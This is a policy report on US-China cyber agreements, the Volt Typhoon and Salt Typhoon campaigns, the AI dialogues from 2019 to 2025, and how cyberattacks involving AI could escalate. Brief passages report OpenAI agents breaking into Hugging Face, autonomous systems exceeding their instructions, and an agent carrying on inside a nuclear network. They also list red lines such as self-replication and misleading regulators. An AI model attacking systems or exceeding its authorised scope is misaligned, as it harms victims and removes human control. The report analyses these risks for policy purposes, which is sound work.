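In the 2015 agreement, the two presidents also welcomed a report that a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, finished that July. The experts listed voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime. One norm is that a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. Another is that states should help when someone attacks a foreign country's infrastructure from their territory.

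These norms address sabotage, which Obama and Xi had left out of their promise. Enforcing them is hard because they are not binding and no UN body investigates or rules on complaints. A victim state has to identify the attacker on its own, often by revealing how its intelligence services know, and then decide on a punishment. Each government also decides for itself what counts as critical infrastructure.

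The norm is also weak against pre-positioning, in which a hacker gains hidden access to a system such as a water plant without damaging it or interrupting its service. The government behind the hacker can argue that it has respected the norm until it uses the access.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that has been entering infrastructure networks on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases, since mid-2021. Its victims include utilities, transport companies and communications providers. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that in May 2023 Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, and connects the campaign with a possible war over Taiwan. The group's purpose is an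 inference, but a fairly strong one, because a water utility has few secrets that would interest a foreign spy.

In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted a network of hijacked devices that the group used to hide its activity. The hackers then relied more on another system, which researchers at Lumen, an American telecoms company, described in October 2026. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) summarises their findings. The group passes its traffic through a chain of hacked home routers and other equipment, dismantles the chain after about four hours on average, and can build a new one in under two minutes. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, and its lead researcher said that "there isn't one network to take down". *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources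 who say that Energy Department facilities were also affected.

*The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, argues that American countermeasures have not changed China's behaviour. It says US operations have interrupted individual campaigns without seriously weakening China's ability to run new ones.

Salt Typhoon, by contrast, is mainly a spying operation against telephone and internet companies. Its hackers broke into several large American carriers, collected records of who had called whom, and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Analysts widely attribute the group to the Chinese government and link it to the Ministry of State Security, according to Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026). The carriers had been easy targets. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports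 that the US government received a warning four years ago that weaknesses in the country's telecoms networks had created a "perilous" situation.

Neither campaign clearly violates the 2015 promise. Salt Typhoon looks like the ordinary espionage that Obama and Xi tacitly allowed, and Volt Typhoon does not seem to be stealing for anyone's commercial benefit. Washington has therefore had to condemn both without citing a specific promise that Xi broke.

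### Denials and counter-accusations

China denies responsibility for both. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center called Volt Typhoon an American invention and blamed a criminal ransomware gang for the activity. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December had made remarks that the Americans present understood as an indirect admission and a warning about Taiwan. Beijing has not confirmed this account.

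The argument over Salt Typhoon continued in August 2026. Investigators for the US House of Representatives found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms had kept equipment and network connections in the United States despite official crackdowns. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers. Chinese experts replied in the state-run *Global Times* that the claims had no factual basis and misunderstood how global communications work (Chen, 2026, *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*). They are partly right, because internet traffic crosses many companies' networks, so appearing on a route does not prove that a company helped the hackers.

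Beijing accuses the United States of doing the same. In 2022 Chinese investigators said that the NSA had broken into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees as wanted for cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long intrusion into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. Power grids, banks and phone networks depend on accurate time, so this accusation resembles the one Washington makes about Volt Typhoon.

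Outsiders cannot check most of these claims, but Snowden's documents make it hard to dismiss them as a group. American policy also gives Chinese officials reason to doubt a US promise of restraint. In a strategy released in 2018, US Cyber Command, the military's hacking organisation, promised to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", which means operating inside foreign networks. Ferren and colleagues want Washington to do more of this.

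### Lessons for a pledge on AI-run attacks

The 2015 agreement suggests that Beijing will sign a pledge when refusing would harm its interests, and that it will most readily give up hacking it has already decided to reduce. Washington is unlikely to give up more. Since 2025, hackers have used AI to run much of an intrusion, and neither government has an obvious reason to deny its own services a tool that rivals and criminals have.

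Compliance with the 2015 agreement depended on the hacker's motive, which investigators could rarely establish. A ban on "AI-run" attacks would depend on whether a person or a model was giving the commands, which may be no easier for the victim to determine. An attack's speed might offer a clue, but a human team with good software can also be fast. The two governments could check compliance more easily if they banned attacks on specific targets, such as hospitals or nuclear command and control, regardless of whether a person or a model gave the commands.

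They would also have to decide whether the ban covered access to systems or only damage to them. If it covered only damage, Volt Typhoon could continue with an AI system doing the work. If it covered access too, China would have to give up the access to American infrastructure that it has spent at least five years building, and the United States whatever access it has in China. Nothing since 2015 suggests either government would agree to that.

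A pledge might still reduce attacks for a time. Joyce said hacking had fallen dramatically even as he accused China of cheating, which is good evidence that American companies fared better in the years after 2015 than in the years before. But analysts still disagree about how much of that improvement came from the agreement. To avoid the same argument about an AI pledge, the two governments or independent researchers would need to start counting attacks before anyone signed it.

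How long the effect lasted would probably depend on politics. American prosecutors have charged Chinese hackers repeatedly since 2014 and are likely to do so again while the AI Dialogue is running. If Beijing reacts as it did to the first indictment, it will suspend the talks and perhaps the incident channel, unless the two sides have agreed beforehand to keep responding to each other despite criminal cases.

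## The first talks on AI, 2019 to 2025

American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI for more than four years when their governments first met about AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The governments did not hold a second meeting before 2026. Their most important agreement in those years was a sentence about nuclear weapons, and the experts had reached the same position some months earlier.

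### The experts go first

Brookings and Tsinghua opened their Track 2 dialogue in Beijing on 23 October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V*. The South China Morning Post reported that the dialogue's leaders were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, the president of Brookings and a former commander of US forces in Afghanistan. Two private foundations paid for the meetings, and the teams regularly met in neutral countries.

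*The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), an interim report by Tsinghua CISS, records nine rounds of talks by February 2024. The Chinese team it lists included two retired senior colonels, a professor of military law and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Retired Chinese officers are unlikely to discuss weapons with Americans without permission, so Beijing presumably approved.

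Much of the work was on vocabulary. By February 2023 the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms for a joint glossary and the American side 42, and they had interpreted 25 of them together. A year later, in Munich, they discussed the first six, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared the definitions each government's agencies had published so that each side could see what the other meant, and did not try to write shared ones. A second working group was to simulate typical military uses of AI and work out how to respond when something went wrong.

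The two teams also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and stay under human oversight, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They counted the use of AI by hackers and terrorists among the risks, two years before Bessent made it the main American reason for talks. Brookings suggested that the official talks cover AI systems that could help someone attack hospitals, dams or power grids, and asked which channels the governments should use if a deepfake video from one country started to spread in the other.

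It is hard to say how much of this reached the two governments. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits the dialogue with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting, which is plausible, since former officials took part and the subjects overlapped. But two members of the Chinese team, Xiao and Zhu, write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the discussions "progressed haltingly" from 2019 to 2024 because of the two countries' growing strategic differences.

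Beijing had meanwhile published its own views in the Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The paper asked countries to keep weapon systems under human control, to make sure that people could suspend them at any time, and to avoid using immature technology that might have serious consequences. It also asked major powers to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage", in practice a request to the United States. It did not mention nuclear weapons. It objected to "overstretching the notion of national security" and to man-made barriers in science and technology, ten months before Washington imposed its main export controls on advanced AI chips.

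The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brought in a different group, mostly computer scientists worried about extreme risks from AI. They first met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, then in Beijing in March 2024. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that 24 people signed the Beijing statement. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, as well as Fu Ying and employees of the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and ByteDance.

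IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

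The signatories wanted governments to enforce these limits by registering the largest models and training runs, and by admitting foreign AI products only from countries whose rules passed an international audit. Neither government adopted the scheme, and the two companies' employees made no commitments on their employers' behalf.

A developer crosses the line on cyberattacks by building a model capable of such attacks, even if no one misuses it. Developers have very likely done so already, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It is too late to prevent such models from being built, so a protocol that the two governments signed today would have to control their use.

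The scientists met again in Venice in September 2024 to discuss enforcement. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they asked experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting and contingency plans through an international body. This was the closest these early dialogues came to the incident channel of 2026, although the scientists had many countries in mind, not just the US and China.

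A third group had better political connections. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, led the American side at a video meeting in August 2024. The president of CPIFA, a Chinese foreign-affairs institute, led the Chinese side, which included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington (CPIFA, 2024).

### The governments agree to talk

In November 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety in Britain, promising with the European Union and 25 other countries to cooperate more on the risks of frontier models. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) notes that China had also just announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative. Beijing seems to have valued that initiative more. In a speech on AI governance the following March, Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had represented China at the summit, cited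 the Chinese initiative and a new UN resolution on AI but apparently not the Bletchley Declaration. AI Safety in China suggests this reflects China's preference for working through the UN. The United States had proposed the resolution, and China co-sponsored it along with more than 120 other countries.

Two weeks after the British summit, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their officials should hold talks on AI. They announced no ban on AI in autonomous weapons or in the control of nuclear warheads, although many people had expected more than talks. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) cites a newspaper report from days before the meeting that the two presidents were about to pledge such a ban. Biden's aides said only that Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, would keep discussing the nuclear question with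 Wang Yi, China's top diplomat.

### One day in Geneva

The officials met on 14 May 2024 and issued separate summaries. The American summary is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The newsletter Geopolitechs translated the Chinese summary, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) gives the agenda Beijing announced the day before the meeting.

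| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra (White House) and Seth Center (State Department), both responsible for technology policy | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Others present | Commerce Department | Science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
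| Subject | AI risk and safety | Risks of the technology, global governance, "other issues of respective concern" |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions and pressure on Chinese AI |
| Wish | Open lines of communication on AI risk | A leading role for the UN in governing AI |

Both sides described the tone as constructive, but they produced no joint statement or project. When the Americans complained of "misuse", they were accusing the Chinese government itself, probably over surveillance, disinformation and human rights, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Bessent meant something different by the word in 2026. An agreement to keep dangerous models away from terrorists would not have addressed the earlier complaint.

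The two delegations differed more in who led them and why they had come than in technical expertise. The talks' failure is often explained as American technical experts facing Chinese diplomats, which is roughly right about the leaders. But the Chinese delegation also included the internet regulator and the science and industry ministries, which deal with AI at home, and Chhabra and Center were policy officials, not engineers. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing saw the dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used talks on climate change, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. A diplomat trying to steady the whole relationship had good reason to bring up chips, and the last item on the Chinese agenda gave him an opportunity.

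Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at Brookings, blames poor preparation. In a Brookings podcast, he called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. Better preparation might have exposed the disagreement over chips earlier, but it would not have settled it.

MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. That seems doubtful, because neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry and neither summary mentions weapons.

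### The sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden met Xi for the last time as president on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Each government contributed language it already used. The nuclear commitment had been an American position for years, and the phrase about developing AI prudently comes almost word for word from China's 2021 position paper.

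China's first account, the Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), contains the nuclear commitment but nothing about military AI in general. Less than four hours later, the ministry added the missing part in a second account from its spokesperson.

#### Why it took a year

The agreement took a year of diplomacy, even though neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, written after the Woodside summit, gives several reasons for the delay. The two governments had hardly discussed military AI with each other. The United States had already made the commitment on its own in 2022, so it had nothing new to offer China in return. People also tend to value a proposal less when it comes from a rival, which psychologists call reactive devaluation.

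The wording probably mattered too. The United States, Britain and France had committed themselves to human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. *Informing* is a broad term that covers the analysis of radar data and the advice a president receives. In February 2023 Washington put this language into a draft declaration on military AI for other countries to join, but removed it by November because some governments besides China also had doubts about it and might not have signed.

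At a conference on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries present endorsed a non-binding text that called for human control over "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports that China did not. Two months later Xi accepted the Lima wording, which covers only "the decision". When a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan would not speculate. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," he said, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The narrower wording suggests that Beijing did not have to change its position much.

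It is not clear how much the Geneva meeting contributed to the nuclear agreement. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats the agreement as a product of that dialogue. But Biden's aides had left the question to Sullivan and Wang from the start, and the two men met for two days near Beijing in August 2024, so their talks probably contributed more.

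#### What it leaves out

The Lima agreement applies only to the final decision to use nuclear weapons, not to the long process that leads up to it. For example, an AI system analysing satellite images might mistake a satellite launch for a missile attack. A second system could then select targets for retaliation and rank one option first. With only a few minutes to decide, the president trusts the systems and approves that option. A human has made the decision, as the two leaders agreed, but all his information about the supposed attack came from AI systems.

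*Early warning* and *decision support*, the first two steps in this example, are therefore outside the agreement. The two leaders also did not define "human control", so each government can decide how much time and independent information a leader needs for the decision to be really his own. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argues that the two countries should discuss these wider dangers, including AI errors and the effects working with AI might have on people's judgment.

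The agreement on nuclear use does not cover conventional forces either. If an autonomous drone fired on a ship in the Taiwan Strait, only the promise to be prudent would apply, and that promise is too vague for either side to accuse the other of breaking it.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua CISS, considers it unrealistic to ban AI from nuclear command and control altogether. He would rather see the two countries work out detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks, and bring Russia, Britain and France into the agreement. This seems the better approach, because a total ban would also exclude software that could make nuclear war less likely by helping to spot false alarms.

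Neither side can check the other's compliance, but this matters less than usual because each has its own reasons to comply. In a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander describe the agreement as two parallel declarations. In their view, the governments negotiated when and how to announce a policy that each would have followed anyway. Sullivan said there was no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. The immediate gain in safety was therefore small. Chatham House sees more value in the two countries having shown that they could agree on anything in this area. Sullivan called the agreement "the start of something", but nothing followed for a year and a half.

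### Why there was no second round

In August 2024, ten weeks before the American presidential election, Wang and Sullivan agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*.

The dispute over chips made another meeting soon less likely. In Lima, Xi criticised the policy of "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's name for strict controls on a small number of advanced technologies. Sullivan told reporters that Biden had defended the policy and that he would urge the next administration to keep it. Because the US would not negotiate over export controls, the Chinese diplomats who led the dialogue could expect little from another meeting.

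But export controls on chips cannot explain the whole gap. They were still in force in 2026, when the governments agreed to talk again, and Beijing had accepted a second round in August 2024 without getting them lifted. The change of administration better explains the gap in 2025. Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurance Trump's team would carry the AI agreement forward. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety and made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. The next month Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that too much regulation could paralyse AI's development.

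Camp and Bachman (2025) noted in April 2025 that the new administration had not indicated whether it would continue the talks. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, they recommended holding a dialogue on military AI, putting AI at the top of the agenda when Trump and Xi met, and bringing more scientists into the Track 2 meetings. They also thought the release of DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model, had intensified the competition. Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, but the AI talks did not resume. According to Geopolitechs, Washington stayed lukewarm about them, and the two governments' real bargaining over AI concerned chips and computing power.

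One obstacle from 2024 became smaller during the break. China had started to put more into AI safety, and the Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, found the results similar to his own company's. No one called a second Geneva meeting in 2025, but it might have had more technical ground to cover than the first.

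### Two plans in one week

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and three days later China presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. IDAIS also met in Shanghai that week, and its scientists again called for international cooperation.

The American plan was to win the competition in AI through fewer rules for developers, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI to friendly countries. The administration also wanted to enforce export controls more strictly and counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that set rules for AI. On safety, the plan gave federal agencies the job of testing frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

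China addressed its plan to all countries, especially developing ones. It wanted the UN to be the main forum and offered to help poorer countries build their own AI. It also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which it has since launched in Shanghai. In the section on safety, China called for countries to share systems for testing risks, exchange information about threats and make arrangements for emergencies.

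Neither plan proposed talks between Washington and Beijing, and the diplomacy in each made such talks harder. China wanted to settle the rules in forums where the United States intended to resist Chinese influence. Camp and Bachman had already identified the role of the UN as a basic disagreement between the two countries, and the plans confirmed it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that some American officials now see the Shanghai organisation as a rival to their own alliances on AI.

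The sections on safety were more compatible. Both governments wanted to test powerful models for dangerous abilities, and officials could compare their methods without agreeing on the UN or chips. China's interest in sharing threat information was also a partial basis for a warning system, although Beijing had a global one in mind.

The two plans also both supported open-weight models, which makes a protocol against misuse harder to write because a terrorist can download these models and nobody can recall them. China's leading developers publish most of their models, and its plan encouraged them to continue. The Trump administration wrote that open models had "geostrategic value" and promised them a supportive environment, as Brookings points out.

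## How a cyberattack involving AI could escalate

A cyberattack could lead to a war that nobody wanted if the government that discovers it misjudges who did it, why, or how much damage they intended. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes how each of these mistakes could convince a government that a rival was trying to disable its nuclear weapons, even though the hackers thought their actions were fairly harmless. AI makes such mistakes more likely because it speeds up attacks, lets hackers run more of them at once and makes it less clear who, if anyone, gave the order. But governments have hardly ever answered a cyberattack with military force, and scholars disagree about whether that restraint would last in a serious crisis.

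### Espionage that looks like preparation

Hackers usually have to spend a long time inside a network before they can do it much damage. They map the system, find the most important machines and make sure they can get back in. Spies do much the same, so it is hard to tell whether an intruder is preparing for an attack, known as pre-positioning, or only gathering intelligence.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article about a possible US–China crisis, explains how this could lead to fighting. Suppose Chinese hackers enter the network of an American regional command in peacetime and hide code there. Months later a Chinese and an American military aircraft collide, and both governments prepare for trouble. American defenders search their networks more thoroughly and find the intrusion. A burst of messages between the hidden code and its operators might mean an attack is coming, but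 routine spying can produce one too. If American leaders think they are about to lose the network, they have a reason to attack while it still works.

They might also decide that the hackers are bluffing, or that a war would do them more harm than losing the network. The article found that the US recognised in its official policy that one side could mistake espionage for preparation for an attack. Chinese writers acknowledged that preparations and attacks are hard to tell apart, but did not discuss what a frightened opponent might do next. Public evidence on Chinese thinking is scarce, and Beijing may have studied the question in private.

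AI can shorten the preparation for a cyberattack. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, needed months if not years of reconnaissance. If an AI agent can do similar work in days, defenders can no longer assume that an intruder who arrived last week is only looking around. One team with many agents could also enter dozens of networks at once, and defenders who discovered all these intrusions during a crisis might take them for a coordinated offensive. AI could also help defenders. Acton notes that working out what a piece of malware does can take longer than leaders have to make a decision. Models that read code quickly would reduce that delay.

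Defensive AI could also cause confusion. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Jiang warned that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understood what had happened. Jiang thinks such exchanges could move too fast for people to intervene.

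### Someone else's attack

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. According to Richard Clarke, a White House official, the Americans "assumed" that Baghdad was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

Acton uses the case to show how a crisis can lead a government to blame the wrong country. Attribution improves with time, but leaders in a confrontation may have to act before investigators finish. If the United States found malware in its nuclear networks during a standoff with China, it might feel compelled to assume China was responsible, although Russia and North Korea also have reasons to break in.

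AI increases the number of possible culprits behind a cyberattack. Criminals with capable models can attempt attacks that once required a state's resources, so a skilled intrusion is now weaker evidence of government involvement. An AI system may also attack without being told to, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Melanie Sisson of Brookings points out that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might struggle to tell whether an attack was accidental or ordered.

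The government of the country an attack came from might not know about it. If agents run by a Chinese company started attacking American banks, officials in Beijing might first hear of it from Washington. They could truthfully deny having ordered the attack, but a government that had ordered it would probably deny it too.

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) argue that deniable attacks make retaliation more likely but less intense. If that holds for attacks involving AI, deniable ones would be more likely to cause a series of small reprisals than a sudden war. Each reprisal would still give the other side a reason to retaliate.

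### Damage that spreads

The damage from malicious code is harder to predict than the damage from a bomb. A bomb damages what is near the place it hits, and military planners can often estimate the chance that it will hit a nearby civilian building. Malicious code can travel along any connection, including ones its makers did not know about, so planners would need a complete picture of the target's network and everything attached to it. They normally cannot test the code on the real target, because the defenders might discover it and fix the vulnerability it exploits.

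In 2017 Russian hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world. It cost the shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx about $300 million each, and estimates of the total reach $10 billion. No government treated it as an act of war. Governments might have reacted differently if the same program had shut down American ports during a confrontation over Taiwan.

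Much malware is limited because it works only on the systems its makers wrote it for. Stuxnet turned up on computers in many countries but destroyed equipment only at the Iranian plant. WannaCry, which American officials and others have attributed to North Korea, mostly hit computers running an older version of Windows. An AI agent that could find a new weakness in each system it reached would not have this limit, and its operators would find it harder to predict where it would stop.

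An AI agent could also be more careful than ordinary malware. It could examine each network and leave if it recognised a hospital. But its operators would have to give it the right instructions, and it would have to follow them reliably. The operators could not easily test this beforehand on an enemy's real network.

### Networks shared with nuclear forces

Any of these mistakes would be most dangerous in a network that carries nuclear warnings or orders. According to Acton, the United States uses some early-warning and communications systems for both nuclear and conventional operations. China and Russia may do the same, but they disclose less.

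In a war over Taiwan, China might disrupt the American military's communications to slow its ships and aircraft. If the same systems also served nuclear forces, Washington might conclude that China was disabling them to prepare for a nuclear strike. The American nuclear policy in force when Acton wrote explicitly mentioned a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems. Even a threat to use nuclear weapons would make the war far more dangerous.

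Beijing instead fears that the United States could destroy most of China's nuclear weapons before China launched them. American hackers might enter a Chinese nuclear network only to check that no launch was coming. Chinese officers who discovered the intrusion could reasonably suspect that the hackers were trying to locate mobile missiles. China might then move its missiles or threaten to use them, which would alarm Washington.

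A government might even react to an attack that never happened. If it believes that its rival's hackers can escape detection, it may blame them when an old component fails. Acton adds that the staff responsible for the faulty system would be tempted to encourage this explanation.

The difficulty of gaining remote access to nuclear command and control, and secretly taking control of it, "cannot be overstated", according to a 2020 paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The danger also depends on how a country builds its networks, according to Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. If a few large hubs handle everything, an attacker is more tempted to try to disable the system with a single attack. Sharing the hubs with conventional forces makes an accidental provocation more likely. A separate network with many small hubs is the most resilient,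 but also the most expensive and least efficient.

Schneider thinks the most dangerous cyberattacks are those on data that leaders trust. If AI sorts the warning data, it could make these attacks worse, because an attacker who corrupted the AI's inputs might create a false alarm that no analyst had checked. The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi would not prevent this.

AI also weakens a safeguard on the attacker's side. A human hacker who strayed into a nuclear network would probably recognise the danger and call a superior, while an agent with orders to disable military communications might carry on. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled attacks on the other country's nuclear command or important infrastructure. This rule is sensible, but it would not stop an agent from entering a nuclear network by mistake during an attack that a human had authorised on another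 target.

### The case against alarm

If cyberspace is so dangerous, why has none of this happened? Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, answer that cyberattacks are a poor means of escalating a conflict. (Erica Borghard now publishes as Erica Lonergan, and is the same scholar who sees the current AI talks as confidence-building.) They give four reasons:

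- **Availability.** A government may not have a suitable cyber weapon when it wants one. Access to an important network takes a long time to gain, and a software update can end it. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that his command's tools "rarely last 6 months".
- **Limited damage.** The 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies cut off 225,000 customers for several hours. In 2012 Hurricane Sandy cut off more than 8.5 million people in the United States, some of them for weeks, and about 50 died as a result of long power cuts.
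- **Cost to the attacker.** Using a secret way into a network usually reveals it, and the attacker may lose a valuable source of intelligence.
- **Little appetite for force.** Cyberattacks have not produced the kind of bloodshed that makes the public demand a military response.

They also think the slow pace of cyber conflict helps keep the peace. When defenders close one security hole, attackers have to find another, and leaders can use that time to calm down and talk.

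Borghard and Lonergan knew of only two cases in which a state had answered hacking with military force: American drone strikes on the Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Both targets were armed groups with little ability to escalate in return. They also cite a survey of incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014, in which most responses stayed close to the level of the original attack. A paper from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, found a similar pattern in data up to 2016, with cyberattacks neither leading to more cyberattacks nor deterring them.

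This is strong evidence about peacetime but much weaker evidence about a crisis. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US government, pointed out during the Biden administration that nobody had experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) suggests asking under what conditions hacking is dangerous, rather than whether it is. In calmer times, hacking can relieve pressure because it gives a government a way to punish a rival without bombing it. Close to war, the same abilities may tempt a government to strike first.

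AI weakens some of the four reasons more than others. The arguments about availability and pauses depend on how long people need to find and exploit weaknesses, and AI agents already do much of that work faster. The argument about damage has held up better, since a power cut caused by an AI system is no deadlier than one caused by people. But AI could cause many power cuts at once, and the public might then demand a military response. Even Lonergan wrote in November 2026 that the two countries' use of AI in their forces and decision-making creates new and potentially destabilising risks.

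A single AI-run attack in peacetime therefore seems unlikely to start a war. The greater danger is an attack that one side discovers when it already expects to fight.

### What people did in experiments

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran a survey experiment to test Americans' reluctance to use force. Slides published by the research firm NSI (2018) show what appears to be the same design, with nine versions of an attack on a US power plant. The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and it caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. Kreps and Schneider found that people were considerably less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack than after other kinds of attack, even when they thought the attacks were comparable in magnitude. Schneider has since suggested that cyberattacks do not provoke the same emotions as more visible uses of state power.

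The experiment isolates the effect of the means of attack well, but the respondents were members of the public, not officials, and they had no advisers and no responsibility for the result.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame that came closer to a real crisis. It involved 580 players in 115 teams, at locations including Stanford University, the US Naval War College, Norway and Thailand. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power facing an equally strong neighbour.

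In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons for a time. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. The third group was in both situations, and the fourth was in neither.

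| What the team faced | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used its cyber weapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a cyber weapon | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Had a cyber weapon and was vulnerable to one | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9% of all teams did in the second. Teams whose weapons were vulnerable to hacking did not rush to launch them while they still could. Many of their players said the vulnerability made them more cautious, partly because they doubted that their weapons would work. This counts against the idea that fear of hacking would quickly drive a government to strike first.

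The teams with a cyber weapon behaved more dangerously. They tended to trust it, although the researchers had described its effects as uncertain. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of these plans included a cyberattack on its nuclear command. About 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon put one in their plans anyway.

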